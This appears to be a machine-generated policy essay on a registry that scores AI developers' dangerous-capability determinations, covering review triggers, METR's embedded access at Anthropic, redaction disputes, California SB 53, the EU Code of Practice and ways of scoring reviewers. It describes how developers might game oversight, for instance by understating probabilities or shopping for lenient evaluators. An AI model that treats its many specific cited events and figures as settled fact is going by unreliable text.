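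A wide gap between the developer's estimate and an outside evaluator's can be visible on the day of the call. The registry could order a review when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the level at which the developer would add safeguards, or when their odds differ by a factor of five or more. If that level is 5 per cent, estimates of 2 per cent from the developer and 10 per cent from the outsider would meet both conditions. This trigger is meant for cases like the disagreement between Anthropic and METR over the August call on automated research, although neither published a probability. A gap doesn't show who is mistaken, and the outsider may have seen less evidence. The trigger also fails if the developer picks an outsider who is unlikely to disagree.

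Review is also worth more when a probability is close to the action level, because the answer is then more likely to change the decision. With the earlier costs of 1 unit for safeguards and 20 for releasing a dangerous model without them, a review that always found the truth would save

min(1, 20p) − p

where p is the probability that the model meets the threshold. The saving is 0.19 units at 1 per cent, reaches its maximum of 0.95 at 5 per cent, and is still 0.80 at 20 per cent. If the review itself cost 0.3 units, it would pay for itself from about 1.6 per cent upwards. Above 5 per cent the developer adds safeguards anyway, so a review mainly saves it money and it can decide whether to ask for one. The registry should insist only between 1.6 and 5 per cent.

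A developer could avoid this trigger by stating a probability of 1 per cent. The registry should therefore apply the trigger to the corrected probability or to an outsider's forecast, whichever is higher.

| Trigger | When it can first work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 refutations in 20 settled calls | After several years for most developers | Misses a fifth of evaluators with a 20% error rate |
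| Running ratio of 20 | After the third refutation at the earliest | Calls that fail together cause false alarms |
| One serious refutation | After the first re-test | Says little about the overall error rate |
| Gap between developer and outsider | On the day of the call | Depends on who chose the outsider |
| Probability near the action level | On the day of the call | A developer can understate its estimate |

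A new registry would have to rely on the last three triggers in the table. It could add the running ratio as verdicts accumulate, which would be better than the simple count because people will look at the record after every verdict anyway.

### The review available in late 2026

A trigger for independent review is useful only if reviewers exist and can see the evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar statement days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its unnamed sources said the companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The companies had discussed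 having staff watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. The terms appear in a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as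 long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

These terms improve on METR's 2025 agreement with OpenAI, which let the company block some conclusions about risk. They would also let a reviewer send its verdict to a registry.

METR's largest investigation so far shows how much evidence a developer can still withhold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team examined performance data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. The team did not try the unreleased models itself, though Brinsa notes that it had not asked to.

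The agreement for that investigation gave Anthropic the right to redact anything not already public, a much wider right than the one in the October terms. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and which findings depended on it, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that METR warned readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

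The British Parliament could not get the missing evidence either. The chair of the House of Commons business committee wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish operations, replied a week later that the company could not provide the full report or the omitted information, because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

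The narrower October categories might have left more of the report intact, but evidence about how a company improves its models will often be a trade secret too. Reuters gives no figures on this overlap, though one of its sources said it leads to arguments and redactions. A registry should therefore secure the right to see the evidence before a trigger is needed. When a developer makes its first entry, it could agree to let a custodian read everything the reviewers read and confirm that it supports their verdict.

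### Can reviewers be independent of the companies they review?

Anthropic's October conditions for evaluators, like its policy, rule out a financial interest in the company. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it model access and free usage. Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consultancy whose staff will work inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

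Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot check Anthropic at all. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

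The last objection matters most for a trigger. Anthropic and Amodei compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. If a developer can cancel a review that its bad record has triggered, the registry has only requested that review. Social ties are a good reason to have someone outside the developer choose the reviewers, but they do not make a reviewer's findings worthless. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning and, in November, with Anthropic about a threshold.

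### What laws and proposals require

California's Senate Bill 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and to report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it does not require them to hire any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and publish the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report concludes that California still needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

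Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with two exceptions. They don't have to do so if the model is similar to another that is already considered safe enough, or if they looked early for a suitable evaluator and could not find one. Signing is voluntary, although companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that wrongly judged its new model to be as safe as an old one could use the exception for similar models to avoid the tests most likely to expose the mistake.

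Anthropic's policy has the same weakness, because it requires review of heavily redacted reports only for models that Anthropic has judged to be over a threshold. If it mistakenly judges a model to be below the threshold, the requirement doesn't apply just when review is most needed. A trigger based on past determinations would avoid this problem, because the latest determination could not remove the requirement.

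In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a more demanding system to governments. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Within six months of the law taking effect, each developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see unredacted reports, test the most capable models and question the company, then publish a review covering the developer's evidence and reasoning, whether the redactions were appropriate, and any disagreement with the main conclusions.

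Anthropic's proposal also addresses what it calls "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the evaluator that will ask the least of them. A government agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high. One enforcement option would let the agency act if the evaluator lacked independence, time or access, or if a review found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency might fine the developer, block further releases until the developer fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. A suggested safeguard against overreach would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk.

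None of these rules or proposals makes a review depend on how a developer's earlier determinations turned out. Anthropic's proposal could easily accommodate such a rule because it leaves "high-stakes" undefined. A developer whose running ratio had reached 20, or who had just had a serious determination refuted, would be an obvious candidate for a randomly assigned evaluator.

### Reviewing every major call

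Someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe could object that bringing in independent reviewers only after determinations are refuted is too late. By then the developer has released at least one model with the wrong safeguards, and an attacker rather than a tester may have exposed the mistake. A developer can also have a clean record because all its models so far have been weak. Regular review would cover the first dangerous model as well as those released after a mistake. It would also remove a developer's incentive to obstruct re-tests, since a clean record would no longer exempt it from review.

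Finding enough reviewers would be difficult. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year and make three determinations about each model, or 60 determinations a year. A team that needed 11 weeks per determination, as METR did for its study of Anthropic's research, could complete at most four a year, so the registry would need 15 teams. Reviewing all three determinations on a model together would reduce that number, but each determination needs different expertise. METR's published list has 15 evaluations in three and a half years, and most tested a model's abilities without examining the developer's whole argument. With so few experts, requiring a full review of every determination would probably produce many shallow reviews.

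Reviewing a random sample of calls can preserve much of the benefit of reviewing them all. If a developer makes 20 calls, 4 of them wrong, and the registry picks 5 at random for a full review, the sample has a 72 per cent chance of including at least one wrong call. The developer cannot know which calls the registry will pick, so it has to prepare all of them as though a reviewer will read them.

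Every call on a developer's new most capable model should probably get a short outside review, with full reviews for a random sample and for any call that sets off a trigger. The short review need only produce a list of the weakest assumptions and a probability, which would also serve as the outside estimate for the gap trigger. A poor record should then change who controls the full review. A developer with a good record could propose its own reviewer, while one with a poor record would have to accept the registry's choice, give that reviewer everything its own staff used, and wait for the verdict before release. These requirements would give developers a reason to care about the record, which a slightly worse score alone would not do.

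The delay could be expensive, and developers would be right to want a limit on it. A fixed deadline of, say, six weeks would protect them from a slow reviewer, provided the six weeks start only once the reviewer has the evidence. Otherwise a developer could use up the review time by answering questions late.

### Who scores the reviewers?

A reviewer's verdict is itself a determination, so the registry can give it a separate entry. The reviewer would state a probability before learning what other reviewers think, and the registry would score it against the same re-test as the developer's. Suppose the developer puts the chance that testers will later refute the call at 3 per cent, and the reviewer puts it at 25 per cent. The reviewer would get the better score on the same question if testers refute the call, and the developer would if it stands.

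Comparing a developer's record with a reviewer's is fairest when both saw the same evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a revised review of Anthropic's February report, drew on a confidential supplement that included an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster research. A reviewer without that supplement might have scored worse through no fault of its own. Each entry should therefore list the evidence the reviewer had and any requests the developer refused.

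Scores alone would take years to expose a bad reviewer. If 5 per cent of calls are wrong, a reviewer that approves everything has a 46 per cent chance of approving 15 in a row without a mistake. The registry can test reviewers sooner by giving them old reports with planted flaws, such as a missing survey answer or a test run with too small a budget, and counting how many flaws they find. It should also give some cases to two reviewers who don't know about each other. If they often disagree, a single reviewer's verdict is less reliable than its confident wording suggests.

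Outside scientists could also judge a reviewer by its published reasoning as soon as its report appears. Cotra thinks these scientists bring different incentives as well as fresh ideas, because a catastrophe would hurt them but they gain much less than company staff from faster progress. Their judgments are much less reliable when the developer has redacted the evidence, so a government agency that rated reviewers on their public reasoning would partly be rating how much the developer let them publish.

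Checking the registry doesn't require an endless series of expert panels, because other people can repeat the re-tests behind its verdicts, at least where the model is still available and the threshold can be tested safely. Re-tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold that depends on judgement, such as the one for automated research. A reviewer's score on such a threshold will largely measure agreement with other experts, so the registry should keep it separate from scores based on demonstrations.
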